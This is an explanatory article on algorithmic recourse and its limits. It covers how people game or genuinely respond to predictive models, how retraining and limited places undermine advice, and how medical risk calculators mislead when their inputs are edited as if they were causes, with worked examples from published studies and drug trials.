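König and colleagues argue that real improvement is better than gaming the model for both applicant and employer. They hold this even though an applicant who needs a job soon may find polishing a GitHub profile much more attractive than spending years on a degree. An employer that guarantees acceptance in return for gaming has made "a binding commitment to misclassification". Without a guarantee, applicants may put effort into gaming the model and then find that it has changed, whereas a real improvement will count in their favour under any accurate model.

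This argument is convincing about what employers should recommend and promise, but less so as advice to the applicant, who may be applying only once and may not care how next year's model works.

The argument also assumes that the target is worth improving. Suppose landlords use a model to predict which tenants will complain about repairs, and reject them. "Improvement" would then mean becoming less likely to complain about problems such as a leaking roof, and a tenant who fooled the model would have done nothing wrong. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. Miller and colleagues note that people usually judge gaming from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite work by Jenna Burrell and colleagues, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over a decision rule.

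Another objection is that an honest explanation should reveal how a model can be gamed. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, respond that people should get a full account of the model on request, but a guarantee of acceptance only for actions that bring improvement. They also encourage decision-makers to record causes of the outcome where possible, since a model that predicts well from causes alone is hard to game.

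### Contesting the decision

Some rejected people have nothing to improve. About 5% of the visitors whom the hospital turns away for their symptoms don't have Covid. For someone with hay fever, cough drops would correct the hospital's mistake, but advice to get vaccinated wouldn't help.

Such a person may prefer to contest the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain that recourse assumes the decision was correct, while contesting starts from the possibility that it was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, write that people use recourse to try to change a future decision and contest to try to change a past one.

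People need different information to change a decision through their own actions than to object to it. König and colleagues imagine someone who can't enter an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. Recourse would leave out the country because nobody can change it, but the person needs to know about it to object. They therefore recommend offering explanations that include such factors alongside the advice.

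This kind of explanation is often not enough to overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved the chance of approval. This suggests that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's record, but the refusal may still be correct. Huang and Grote also consider counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and point out that the person affected bears the burden of finding them. They suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their choice on the model.

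Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade decision-makers by their own standards. One is that the record contains a mistake and the correct value would change the decision. Another is that equally well-supported models make different predictions about the person. The third is evidence the model didn't use that outweighs the evidence it used. For example, if the visitor with hay fever tested negative for Covid, the hospital would have a good reason to let them in the same day.

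## What happens when many people follow the advice?

If hundreds of the hospital's visitors hide their coughs with cough drops, not coughing will no longer be good evidence that a visitor is healthy. Once the hospital trains a new model on those visits, it will give symptoms less weight, and cough drops will no longer get anyone admitted.

A model in use changes the world it predicts, and so changes the data its successor learns from. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect performative prediction in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs an apology rather than describing one. The effect can occur without anyone cheating. In one of the paper's examples, a navigation system recommends the fastest road after a concert, and so many drivers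 take it that it is no longer the fastest.

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it expects them to default, and the higher payments then cause the default.

To make this precise, let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that arise once the model is in use. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on old data. The institution will actually experience

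performative risk of θ = average error of model θ on D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) gives the same model back. A stable model needs no further retraining, but another model might still make fewer errors on the data that its own use would produce.

### Why a retrained model rejects the same record

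König and colleagues apply this idea to recourse. They call a recourse method performatively valid if the best possible retrained model still accepts every record that the old model accepted, no matter how much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

The student example shows how validity can fail. Suppose a course admits students who are more likely than not to have at least average knowledge, meaning Y ≥ 0. Given C and E, knowledge is normally distributed around (C + E)/2 with variance 1/2, so

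P(Y ≥ 0 | C, E) = Φ((C + E)/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The course therefore admits anyone for whom C + E is at least 0. A student who has studied little, with C = −1, needs a mark of 1. Among the original students with that record, exactly half have Y ≥ 0.

Now suppose every rejected student with C = −1 gets the mark raised to 1 without learning anything. The share of them with Y ≥ 0 depends on what happens to the noise:

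- **Fresh noise.** Knowledge is −1 + U_Y with a new U_Y, which has to be at least 1. The share is Φ(−1), or about 16%.
- **The same noise.** These students were short of a mark of 1, which is further evidence that they know little. Among all students with C = −1, 92.1% have a mark below 1, and 10.7% have a mark below 1 and also Y ≥ 0. The share is 0.107/0.921, or about 12%.

The new records look exactly like those of students who earned a mark of 1, so a model can't separate the two groups. With the same noise and equally large groups, about 31% of the students with this record have Y ≥ 0. That share is below half for any other mixture too, so the retrained model rejects everyone with this record, including the students who earned their mark. As more students follow the advice, the mark carries less information, and the boundary for these students moves towards C = 0, which a regrade can't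 reach.

Studying doesn't have this problem. If a student with C = −1 and E = −1 raises C to 0 and keeps the same noise, the mark E also rises to 0. The difference E − C, which is all we can learn about the noise from the record, is 0 before and after. Half of the students who reach C = 0 and E = 0 in this way have Y ≥ 0, the same share as among the original students with that record, so there is no error for retraining to correct.

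### When advice about causes also fails

König and colleagues prove that, without hidden confounders, recourse can lose its validity in only two ways. The advice may be to change effect features, as with the regraded exam. Or effect features may influence who gets advice and what they are advised to do, which can invalidate recourse even if the advice is to change only causes.

Their counterexample involves applicants for a programming job, half of whom have a degree. Each applicant has an unrecorded level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one need more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are active.

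The employer accepts a record if at least half of the people who have it are qualified. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and everyone without a degree who is active. It rejects people who have no degree and are not active, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they get a degree, only those with an autonomy above 0.45 become qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or about 18% of them.

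The degree did help, since none of these people were qualified before. But they now have the same record as other degree holders, who are much more likely to be qualified. If these people make up a fifth of the degree holders in the new data, the qualified share falls to 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 55% = 47.6%, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree. GitHub activity had identified applicants with low autonomy, but the new record no longer contains that information.

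Improvement-focused recourse, which aims to change the target itself, might not have prevented this. Its individual version would have estimated an 18% chance of success and would not have recommended the degree at any reasonable threshold. Its subgroup version would have used the 55% figure for all degree holders, so it would have recommended the degree to anyone willing to accept a 50% chance.

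König and colleagues identify two conditions under which advice to change only causes stays valid. Either fresh noise replaces the old, or the noise stays the same but enters the equations simply, for example by adding to the causes or multiplying them, so that the old and new records give the same information about it. Outside these conditions, the only sure remedy is a model that ignores effect features, which can be much less accurate.

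### How large the effect was in simulations

König and colleagues then simulated the whole cycle in five synthetic settings and in one based on real data about college students, in which the model predicts first-year grades. Each setting had one cause feature and one effect feature. Rejected people followed the advice exactly, and their noise stayed the same. The researchers retrained the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. The table gives the percentage-point change in the acceptance rate of advised people when the retrained model replaced the original.

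| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse, individual version | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise adds | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, noise multiplies | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise adds | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise multiplies | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubed sum of cause and noise | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

On the college data, the subgroup version of causal recourse did about as badly, dropping 79 points. Improvement-focused recourse still worked even in settings the theory doesn't cover. With cubed sums, people who followed its individual version were more likely to be qualified than others with the same record.

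The researchers set the costs so that effect features were easier to change than causes. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse therefore always recommended changing the effect, and improvement-focused recourse always recommended changing the cause. The results show how bad the outcomes are when the easy change is superficial, as with GitHub commits, but not how often this happens. The simulations also assumed a correct causal model. In the college setting, this model consisted of a causal diagram from earlier work and linear equations fitted to the data.

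### Training the model and the advice together

A lender could anticipate these responses when it trains the model, instead of correcting for them afterwards. Avasarala and colleagues propose a method for linear scoring rules in which the lender repeats three steps:

1. Work out which action each client would take under the current rule, weighing a higher score against the effort.
2. Use the causal diagram to calculate how these actions would change the clients' features and their true scores.
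3. Fit a new rule to the altered data.

The rule is performatively stable when it stops changing. The researchers prove that this happens if people respond weakly enough relative to the curvature of the error function. Their proof guarantees convergence only when κ, which measures the strength of the response, is below about 0.00000001, but in practice the method often worked for far larger values.

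They tested it on partly synthetic loan data with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, which they condensed to six features. On the Taiwanese data, the rule settled within a few rounds for every κ they tried. On the loan data, it never settled when κ was 5 or more, though a variant that adjusts the rule in small steps made steady progress. On both datasets, the stable rule had a smaller error after people responded than a rule trained in the ordinary way, and the gap grew with κ. The stable rule also came close to the best rule found by a long random search.

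These gains don't show that anyone would have become more likely to repay, because the clients' "true" scores were the output of a model fitted to the data. The method's formula also gives every client the same best action, so all the records shift by the same amount. A rule with an adjustable constant could compensate for this shift without changing its weights, but the rule in the paper has no constant. The problem is harder with real clients, who respond in different ways.

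Retraining more often may not help either. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model populations of lenders and applicants in which successful strategies spread. In their model, offering recourse could steer unqualified applicants towards real improvement, but when lenders adapted faster, unqualified applicants could end up mostly faking their data. The result is purely theoretical, but it is a reason not to assume that lenders can discourage gaming by responding quickly.

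### When there are only so many places

Advice can fail even if the scoring rule never changes and everyone who follows it truly improves. Suppose ten applicants have scores from 1 to 10 and there are four places, so the lowest successful score is 7. The applicants with 5 and 6 learn this, and both improve enough to score 7. Three places go to the applicants with 8, 9 and 10, and three people with a score of 7 now compete for the last one. If the institution draws lots, each has a one in three chance, so each of the two who followed the advice will probably still be rejected, and the applicant who had a 7 all along will probably lose a place.

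Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, tests this situation on four real datasets about income and credit and two synthetic ones. By default, 40% of people get a place. The scoring model stays fixed, and the institution moves the threshold to fill the available places. When all rejected people who could reach the old threshold did so, they spent effort, but hardly more of them got in than if nobody had acted. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), an earlier simulation of repeated applications, suggests a useful measure of this problem called recourse reliability, which is the share of people who succeeded among those who acted on the advice and expected to succeed.

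Jabbari instead proposes calculating where the threshold will end up and using that to choose both the targets and the people who receive advice. Personal targets got the most people accepted but required a lot of effort. In one test on Californian income data, raising the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 units increased the share of rejected people who were then accepted from 10% to 51%, at an average effort of 1.11 units. A single higher target for everyone achieved about the same share with 0.61 units.

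Advising fewer people can also reduce wasted effort. In one synthetic test, giving personal targets to everyone who could reach the old threshold, rather than to a selected group, raised average effort by half but raised the share accepted only from 13.9% to 14.4%. However, selection leaves some people without advice. On one of the income datasets, 84% of the men who could have reached the old threshold received advice, compared with 67% of the women. The share accepted rose by 23 percentage points among initially rejected men and 11 among initially rejected women.

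Policies of this kind don't add places. If there is room for 40 of 100 applicants, at most 40 of the 60 who were rejected could get in, and only if everyone originally accepted lost their place. An institution that promises acceptance at a particular score is therefore also promising that not too many other applicants will reach it.

With several lenders, advice can also send too many people to the same one. Suppose lenders A and B can each make one more loan. Two applicants could each qualify at A with an effort of 1, but qualifying at B would take an effort of 2 for the first and 5 for the second. If they are advised separately, both go to A and one is turned down. A planner would send the first applicant to B, and both would get loans. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, calculate the best assignment for larger groups and show how to divide a fixed total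 of loans among lenders so that fewer people have to settle for a harder route. Their method needs a central planner with access to every lender's model, and competing banks have no such planner.

### More approvals, more mistakes

Recourse can also make a lender's decisions less accurate. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, point out that people who make the easiest change that gets them accepted end up at the decision boundary, where the model is least certain. They prove that if the original model is the best possible one and some rejected people follow such advice, the overall error rate goes up. This holds even if people's chances of repaying improve to match their new records.

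In their main example, two equally common groups have normally distributed features, and the best model misclassifies about 12% of people. Out of 100 applicants, a lender using this model would approve 50, of whom 44 would repay and 6 would default. Of the 50 it rejects, 6 would have repaid. Suppose all 50 rejected applicants move to the decision boundary and each really does gain an even chance of repaying. The lender then approves all 100, of whom 69 repay and 31 default, so the error rate rises from 12% to 31%. If the 50 had only gamed the model, without changing their chances of repaying, the error rate would have risen to 50%.

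Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is often harmful. But in the version with true improvement, 25 more people get a loan and repay it, and 25 more default. Whether that is worse than before depends on how the damage from a default compares with the benefit of a good loan, which an error rate leaves out because it weights all mistakes equally. The result also depends on the advice taking people only as far as the decision boundary. If the 50 people had followed advice that gave each of them a 95% chance of repaying, two or three would be expected to default, and the lender would have made fewer errors than it did originally.

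On real datasets about income and home-equity credit, the error rate rose for most combinations of model and recourse method. With the nearest counterfactual on the income data, it rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for gradient-boosted trees. Results on a third dataset were too noisy to interpret. Nobody had observed people's outcomes after recourse, so the researchers estimated them with a separate model.

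A lender that expects to give recourse has a reason to raise its threshold in advance, like the school that required 90 books. Fokkema and colleagues show that if people can only game the model, the lender approves the same people as it would without recourse, but some of them needlessly have to game the model first. If people truly improve, the same people still get loans, and some have to become safer borrowers to qualify. This benefits the lender but does nothing for the people it used to reject.

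### What happens outside simulations

The evidence on recourse and retraining comes from proofs and simulations, but there is field evidence that people change their behaviour when they learn how a model works. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted about them. Some could earn up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they had a high income. Sending more text messages might change that prediction without raising their income.

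When the researchers revealed the decision rules, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. The researchers had measured how hard each behaviour was to change by paying people to do things such as making more calls. When rules took this difficulty into account, their performance fell by only about 8%. Participants found outgoing messages easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and simple totals easier than complicated patterns.

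People did not respond as precisely as the simulations assume. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), participants who saw the rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't see it often moved in the wrong direction. A retrained model would therefore be trained on a more scattered population than if everyone landed exactly on the boundary. In a test on German credit data, Jabbari let only half of the advised people act. About two thirds as many rejected people were then accepted as when everyone acted, for half the total effort.

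The Kenyan experiment tested only gaming, because Björkegren and colleagues left out behaviours that influence the outcome. Real borrowers can either game the model or become more likely to repay. Their paper cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. Those savings could make a borrower safer, or they could be borrowed money that sits in the account until the loan comes through. To find out which, a lender would have to follow applicants from the advice through to repayment, and no published field trial of recourse seems to have done that.

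## Can a medical risk calculator tell a patient what to change?

Doctors also base advice on predictive models, and they can often find out what happened to the people who followed it. In the UK, general practitioners use QRISK, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from facts such as age, smoking and blood pressure. National guidelines recommend considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for anyone whose risk is above 10%.

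Many patients will want to know how to lower their calculated risk. A doctor can answer in seconds by changing "smoker" to "ex-smoker", or a blood pressure of 150 to 130, and running the calculator again. The new score is an associational counterfactual, meaning the risk the model predicts for a patient with those inputs, but the patient will probably take the difference between the scores as the benefit of quitting or of lowering their blood pressure.

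Nobody seems to have counted how often risk calculators are used to advise patients on what to change. Lin, Poppe and colleagues believe the practice is widespread, citing a focus group study of general practitioners (*Making predictions under interventions*, 2024). Matthew Sperrin and others call it common but give no figure (abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, 2021). Aroon Hingorani and Patrick Vallance recommended it in the *British Medical Journal* in 1999, with a warning about bias. *The Impact of 51 Risk Factors on Life Expectancy in Canada* suggests using its life-expectancy model interactively to compare several changes to a person's risk factors. Some clinical trials measure success by a fall in the risk score, which assumes that the person's real risk fell by the same amount.

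### Three estimates for the same patients

Lin and colleagues compared input editing with two causal methods, using PREDICT, a web-based system for assessing cardiovascular risk in New Zealand. Their data covered 453,451 people aged 30 to 74 and were linked to national records of hospital admissions and deaths. The PREDICT model estimates a person's risk of being hospitalized with cardiovascular disease or dying of it within five years.

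The first method was to edit the inputs. For a smoker, the researchers changed the smoking input to "ex-smoker" and left everything else alone.

The second method estimated effects from the records by inverse probability weighting. It compares smokers who had quit by a follow-up visit with those who hadn't, after giving each person the weight

weight = P(what the person did) / P(what the person did, given their recorded features).

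Suppose 11% of smokers quit overall, but 22% of those with a certain age and medical history do. Each quitter in that group then gets a weight of 11/22, or one half. The weights give quitters and non-quitters the same mix of recorded features, so those features can no longer confound the comparison, though unrecorded differences still can.

The third method took effects from published reviews, including reviews of drug trials. Both causal methods then calculated

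new risk = current risk × relative risk.

For example, the published relative risk for quitting smoking is 0.73, which lowers a risk of 3.89% to 2.84%. The table gives the median risk in each group of patients.

| Change | Current risk | Edited inputs | Weighted records | Published effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smoking | 3.9% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Lower cholesterol without drugs | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
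| Start cholesterol drugs | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Lower blood pressure without drugs | 4.9% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Start blood-pressure drugs | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% |

The three methods agree most closely on smoking, although editing gives the largest benefit. One likely reason is that the model's ex-smokers include people who quit long ago, while the patient would be quitting now. The weighted estimate is also very uncertain, because only 2,019 smokers in the follow-up data had quit. Its 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.20 to 1.20, which is compatible with anything from an 80% reduction in risk to a 20% increase.

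For cholesterol, editing gives results close to the published effects, but this is limited support for editing because the two columns describe different changes. The edit lowers the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol to 3.5, while the published effects are for lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L.

The two causal methods' estimates differ most for blood pressure, and here too they measure somewhat different things. The published figure is the effect of lowering blood pressure by 10 points with drugs. The weighted method compares people whose pressure was 130 or less at a single follow-up visit with everyone else, including people whose pressure had fallen to 135. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so some patients in the first group probably just had an unusually low reading at that visit, which would make the estimated benefit too small.

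For blood-pressure drugs, even the direction of the effect is in doubt. Switching only the drug input from no to yes raised the predicted risk by 41% on average. When the researchers also set the blood pressure to 130, the predicted risk still rose by 12%. Weighting the records to adjust for confounding gave an increase of 16%, whereas trials have found that the drugs cut risk by about 27%. Lin and colleagues consider an increase implausible and attribute it to confounding that their adjustments failed to remove. A causal method therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer than editing the inputs if the records lack the important confounders.

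Nobody knows the true effects in these patients, so the study can't show which column is right. The published effects may not carry over from trial volunteers to ordinary patients. "Current risk" is also an imperfect starting point because it is the risk under usual care, and many patients started treatment later. Lin and colleagues recommend trying all the methods and reporting the range. They recommend using edited inputs only with extreme caution, after checking that the effect of the particular edit agrees with trials.

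### When treatment looks harmful

*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) applies the PREDICT model to a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes blood-pressure drugs and has a systolic pressure of 120. Her predicted risk is 15%, and switching the drug input to "no" lowers it to 11%. She should not stop taking her drugs on this evidence. The model has no input for an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, which raises risk and also leads doctors to prescribe the drugs. Taking the drugs is a sign of that history, which stopping them wouldn't change.

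Dropping everyone on the drugs from the training data wouldn't help. The model would still give her a risk of about 11%, because it would have learned only from people healthy enough not to need treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used data only from patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide which new patients should get it.

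Lifestyle advice can go wrong in the same way. In some models of patients with heart disease, obesity predicts a lower risk of death. Obesity is a common cause of heart disease, so patients who developed it without being obese are more likely to have another, more dangerous cause. Gaining weight would not remove that cause. Early in the Covid pandemic, a model fitted to the records of 17 million British adults predicted a lower risk of dying of Covid for smokers than for non-smokers. One likely reason is that the model also included lung diseases that smoking causes. Its developers warned against interpreting the result as causal, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

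Explanation tools pass these patterns on to the user. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a model to diagnose kidney disease. Diabetes caused both the disease and the insulin prescriptions, but the model had no data on diabetes. It was accurate and well calibrated, and its SHAP values ranked insulin as the most important feature. A patient who took this as advice and stopped insulin would endanger their health without protecting their kidneys.

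### Low risk because of good care

A developer might instead leave treatment out of the model. The model then estimates risk under the care that patients in the data received. The model of pneumonia deaths, for example, rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had given them intensive care.

In the 1990s, the researchers compared several machine learning methods for deciding which patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Caruana and colleagues recounted that a neural network was the most accurate, but the team decided against using it on patients. The asthma rule came from a simpler, readable model trained on the same data, and the network could have contained similar rules that nobody would notice.

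The prediction for asthma patients was correct as long as they kept getting intensive care. To decide who can stay at home, a doctor needs to know the risk of death at home instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that asthma patients have a 5% risk of death in hospital and a 20% risk at home, while other patients have 10% and 12%. A hospital that sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk would start with the asthma patients, even though going home would raise their risk by 15 percentage points, compared with 2 for the others.

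QRISK3, a recent version of the British calculator, has a milder form of the same problem. Its developers did not account for people starting statins during follow-up. A patient's predicted risk may therefore be low partly because statins kept similar people healthy, which is a poor reason not to offer the patient a statin.

### How a harmful model can look accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can lead to bad treatment decisions while the usual measure of its accuracy stays the same or even improves. A hospital that checks the model's predictions against outcomes may therefore not notice the harm.

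Their example is radiotherapy for people with incurable cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The following numbers are invented. The hospital has 100 patients with each kind of tumour and used to treat them all. A model correctly predicts that 80% of those with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours will survive six months. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 60%. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours, but without it only 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months.

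| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | Treated, 80 survive | Treated, 80 survive |
| Fast-growing tumours | Treated, 50 survive | Untreated, 30 survive |
| Deaths | 70 | 90 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. When a model makes only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who got the higher prediction and the share of patients who died who got the lower one. Before the model was used, 80 of the 130 survivors had slow-growing tumours (62%) and 50 of the 70 patients who died had fast-growing ones (71%), which averages to 0.66. Afterwards the shares were 80 of 110 and 70 of 90, which averages to 0.75. The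 model caused 20 extra deaths, which raised its AUC because they were among patients with fast-growing tumours, for whom it had already predicted a worse outcome.

The general result covers a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now treats only patients with a high predicted chance of survival. If the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, the model's AUC can't fall after this change. But whether the model did any good depends on the old policy. Some patients may have lost a treatment that worked if the hospital used to treat everyone, or gained one if it used to treat no one, and the AUC can go up in both cases.

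A useful model can also appear to get worse. Suppose 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack, another 100 have a 10% risk, and nobody gets treatment. A clinic then uses a model to find the first group and gives that group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but it also brings the two groups' risks closer together, so the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56. A clinic that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it.

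In simulations, Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC stayed stable or rose across a range of ordinary treatment effects. They also mention a real practice with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, assuming that aggressive treatment would be futile for them. Doctors can't tell from the scores whether that assumption is true.

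### Why unchanged calibration is a bad sign

Calibration is a stricter test than the AUC. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted survival of 50%, half survive. In the radiotherapy example this test does reveal a change, because only 30% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. A common response would be to retrain the model on the new records. It would then predict 30% for these patients, which is correct as long as they go untreated. The hospital would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and it couldn't learn from the new records that this was a mistake, because they would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours.

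Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed the outcome it predicts. The argument is short. For each kind of patient, calibration before means that the prediction equals the old survival rate, and calibration afterwards means that it equals the new one, so the two rates are equal. The difference between them is

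new rate − old rate = (change in treatment) × (effect of treatment),

where the change in treatment is 1 if these patients gain the treatment, −1 if they lose it and 0 if nothing changes. For the product to be zero, either these patients get the same treatment as before, or their treatment changed and made no difference. Any model that led doctors to save lives would have made its own predictions too pessimistic.

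Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for decisions about treatment. They are right about the outcome being predicted, but a model can help in other ways. If the hospital had withheld radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed the same, the model would have remained calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects. The proof also assumes a single yes-or-no feature, so each prediction applies to only one kind of patient. If two kinds of patients share a prediction, a gain for one can hide a loss for the other.

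None of these measures can replace comparing patients' outcomes with and without the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen care teams and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other teams' patients.

### Two drugs that improved the numbers

A calculator's inputs can mislead even when a treatment does change them. Two large drug trials, neither involving AI, show how badly this can turn out. In both, doctors knew from ordinary statistics that a measurement predicted heart disease or death, and companies had drugs that improved that measurement.

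After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors in the 1980s therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this treatment in patients whose extra beats one of the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were also more common on the drugs, with 43 compared with 16 on placebo.

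Torcetrapib raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and people with high HDL have fewer heart attacks. In a trial that Barter and colleagues reported in 2007, 15,067 high-risk patients took a statin, and half of them also took torcetrapib. After a year, the torcetrapib group's HDL had risen by 72% and their LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. Any calculator that uses cholesterol would have shown a large drop in risk. But 93 people taking torcetrapib died, compared with 59 in the other group, and major cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent. The trial ended early because of the deaths.

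Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 points, so the trial alone can't rule out a protective effect of HDL. Later evidence makes a large effect unlikely. A related drug, evacetrapib, more than doubled HDL in a trial of about 12,000 patients, but cardiovascular events were as common as with placebo.

Editing an input can fail to predict a drug's effect if the marker isn't a cause of the disease, or if the drug has other effects that the marker doesn't reflect. Sometimes neither problem arises or matters much. Statins, for example, lower LDL and prevent heart attacks, but doctors know this from trials of statins.

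### Predicting the risk under each option

For a decision about treatment, a patient would ideally know two numbers, the risk with the treatment and the risk without it:

P(disease | do(treatment), x) and P(disease | do(no treatment), x),

where x is the patient's record. Models that estimate such numbers make predictions under intervention. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, searched about 5,000 health papers published up to 2019 and found only 13 that presented or used suitable methods. Three combined a prediction model with effects from outside sources such as trials. The other ten estimated both the risks and the effects from observational data, which requires recording all the important confounders.

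The simplest way to use a trial is to set the model's coefficient for a treatment to the effect found in the trial and estimate the rest of the model from the data. Sperrin and colleagues tested this on the records of four million British patients. They illustrate it with Jane, an invented 65-year-old with diabetes and a systolic pressure of 140. An ordinary model gives her a ten-year risk of 15.3% without blood-pressure drugs and 17.7% with them. Fixing the coefficient corrects this, so that the drugs lower her predicted risk, but a new problem appears at her next visit.

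| Jane's visit | Blood pressure | Risk without and with drugs, using current pressure | Risk without and with drugs, using pressure before treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 140 | 17.3%, 12.8% | 17.5%, 13.0% |
| Three months later, on drugs | 120 | 15.0%, 11.1% | 17.5%, 13.0% |

At the second visit, the model that uses her current blood pressure counts the drugs' benefit twice. The effect measured in the trial already includes the benefit of lowering blood pressure, and the lower reading then reduces the estimated risk again. Sperrin and colleagues correct this by continuing to use her pressure from before treatment, as in the last column.

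This becomes unwieldy with many possible treatments, and few records show who changed their diet. A second approach leaves out individual treatments and uses preset effects for blood pressure, weight and cholesterol. An ordinary model estimates Jane's risk at her first visit, and a separate causal part adjusts that estimate for changes in these factors. Each additional point of blood pressure multiplies the rate of disease by 1.025, so a fall of 20 points divides it by about 1.64 and takes Jane's risk from 16.9% to 10.7%. Losing enough weight to lower her body mass index from 30 to 25 would take it from 16.9% to 15.2%, including the effects of weight loss on blood pressure and cholesterol.

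For the patient, the method works like input editing, but the size of each effect comes from causal evidence, and a causal diagram determines which other inputs change. The method also assumes that two treatments that change a risk factor equally have equal effects through that factor. Developers can add a separate term for a treatment's other effects, but only if they know about them, and nobody could have supplied the right term for torcetrapib before the torcetrapib trial.

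Checking such a model is difficult because no patient is observed both with and without treatment. Sperrin and colleagues couldn't do it convincingly even with four million records. Their main test assumes that the imported effects are correct, so it can't detect errors in them. They also tried a test that keeps only patients who stayed on one course of treatment and weights them to represent everyone. The model appeared miscalibrated on this test, but very few patients accounted for most of the total weight. When they tried to estimate the drugs' effects from the same data, some came out in the wrong direction.

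*Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario in a competing risks framework* describes an attempt to predict how prostate cancer would spread if nobody had surgery. Updating an existing model for this scenario improved its performance only slightly. The researchers expect larger gains where treatment is more strongly related to the outcome.

Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state which decision a model is for and which treatment its predictions assume. For example, the label "ten-year risk if you don't start a statin" includes the key treatment assumption that "ten-year risk" leaves out. They advise measuring the inputs before treatment begins and choosing the confounders separately from the inputs, because the variables that predict well are often not the ones that need adjusting for. They also want the standard reporting checklists for prediction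 models to require this information.

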